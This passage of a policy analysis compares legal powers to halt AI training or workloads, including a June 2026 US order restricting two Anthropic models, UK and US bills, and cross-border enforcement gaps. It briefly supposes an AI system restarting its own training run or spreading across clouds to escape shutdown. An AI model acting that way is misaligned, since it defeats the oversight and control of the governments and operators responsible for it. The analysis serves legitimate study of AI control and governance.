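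A power to block training would have an advantage over a power to close a building, because one order could cover every site, including sites the government did not know about, as long as the developer obeyed. If the government forbade a developer to continue a training run, the ban would presumably apply at AWS, at Google and in the developer's own data centre, so moving the checkpoint would not make the run lawful. If the developer refused, or an AI system was restarting the run by itself, the government would still have to find the machines and order their owners to act. The outline is also aimed at training, so it might not cover a model already in service.

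### The order that withdrew two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to make Anthropic restrict two of its models. The case shows how quickly a government can stop a service if it can give orders to the company that runs it.

According to Anthropic's statement, quoted at length in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

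Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to be sure of complying with the directive, and left its other models running. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the models were being disabled about seven hours after the directive arrived.

Anthropic evidently had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so an order about some customers led it to halt access for all of them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. Such checks would let a future order be narrower, but companies would have to collect more personal information.

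Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls and said it had been working with the company in the meantime, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 returned only for a group of US organisations approved by the government (Newsday, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

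Customers who had built services on these models didn't have the weights, so they could not restart the models at another provider and could only switch to different ones. Because they all depended on Anthropic, the government needed to give an order only to Anthropic.

The episode is weaker evidence about a workload whose operator resists, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and no one is known to have run a copy outside its control. Export law would also be an awkward basis for stopping a purely American service with American users, because it restricts what foreigners may receive.

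The Communications Act of 1934, an older American law, is broader in one respect because it lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. It is unclear whether those facilities include cloud data centres, and a rogue AI system might not count as a threat of war.

### The powers compared

| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Several providers in one order? | Restart elsewhere forbidden? |
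|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's clause, UK (opposed by the government) | Data centres, perhaps not small private ones | A compromise involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk | Probably, within the UK | No |
| Supplier directions, UK (proposed by the government) | Companies that use the supplier | A risk to national security | No, each names one company | Only for the company named |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Operators of very large clusters; developers | Nothing; it required only the ability to shut down | No | No |
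| SB 53, RAISE Act and the Illinois law | Large AI developers | Serious incidents trigger reports, not a halt | No | No |
| Amodei's federal proposal | AI developers | Risky training | In effect, if the developer obeys | Presumably, for the same developer |
| Directive of June 2026, US (since relaxed) | Anthropic | A national-security concern | Not needed, because Anthropic controlled access | Access by foreign nationals was barred everywhere |

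Orders that apply to a building are more useful when the operator resists, because the building's owner can act without the operator's help, but orders to the operator are easier to apply across all its sites. An authority would want both advantages against a resisting operator with sites at several providers, and none of these powers offers both.

### Orders across borders

Suppose the translation company's workload runs on AWS in Frankfurt, in the company's own building in London and at a small cloud provider in Singapore. Britain can send police to the London building. Germany can order the Frankfurt data centre to stop the machines there, and the United States might be able to order AWS, an American company, to do the same. Only Singapore can easily compel the small provider.

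American law therefore reaches much of other countries' computing. In the June debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited a CMA estimate that AWS and Microsoft hold 70–80% of the UK's public cloud market. She warned that the US government can compel such companies to hand over data they store in Britain. She also cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 four days earlier as an example of a foreign decision that could disrupt British public services. Demanding data is different from halting a workload, but in both cases a government acts through a company under its jurisdiction rather than at the data centre itself.

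In October 2026 the British government proposed another clause for the cyber bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The strength of this power would depend on the penalty for refusing to comply. A large American developer has British customers and staff to lose, but a small host with no business in Britain could ignore the order.

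One country's order to stop a workload can also conflict with another country's law. Under rules it issued in 2021, China's commerce ministry can forbid companies to obey foreign laws whose reach into China it judges unjustified. If it did, a Chinese cloud provider that obeyed an American order to stop a workload could be penalized in China.

The usual alternative is to ask the other government to act. Formal requests for legal assistance often take months, so they would do little to interrupt a workload that can restart elsewhere within hours. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime is faster for some purposes because each member must keep a contact point available at all hours. But these contacts mainly help to preserve evidence and find suspects, and China and Russia are not members.

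Governments have good reasons to limit the information they share. Iain Duncan Smith, a Conservative MP, argued in the June debate that the bill could let authoritarian states request information about British computer systems and use it to pursue dissidents. Ministers have since moved to restrict international sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The restriction would make such abuse harder, but it would also prevent British regulators from using the bill to warn Singapore about the small cloud.

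The most important gap is between the United States and China, which have most of the world's largest AI developers. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Officials in RAND's exercises had wanted such a back channel. If an AI system spread from American clouds to Chinese ones, the US government would have an agreed way to tell the Chinese government, and could perhaps pass on the account names and network addresses that a Chinese provider would need.

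A channel for messages between the American and Chinese governments gives neither one authority over the other's providers. An American official could ask for a workload on Alibaba's cloud to be halted, but Chinese officials would decide whether to order it. They might first want proof that the workload was dangerous and that the request was not an attempt to damage a competitor. They might also hesitate to reveal what was running there.

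The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Even if the two governments quickly agreed to act, each would still have to find the machines and identify a law that lets it order their owners to stop them.
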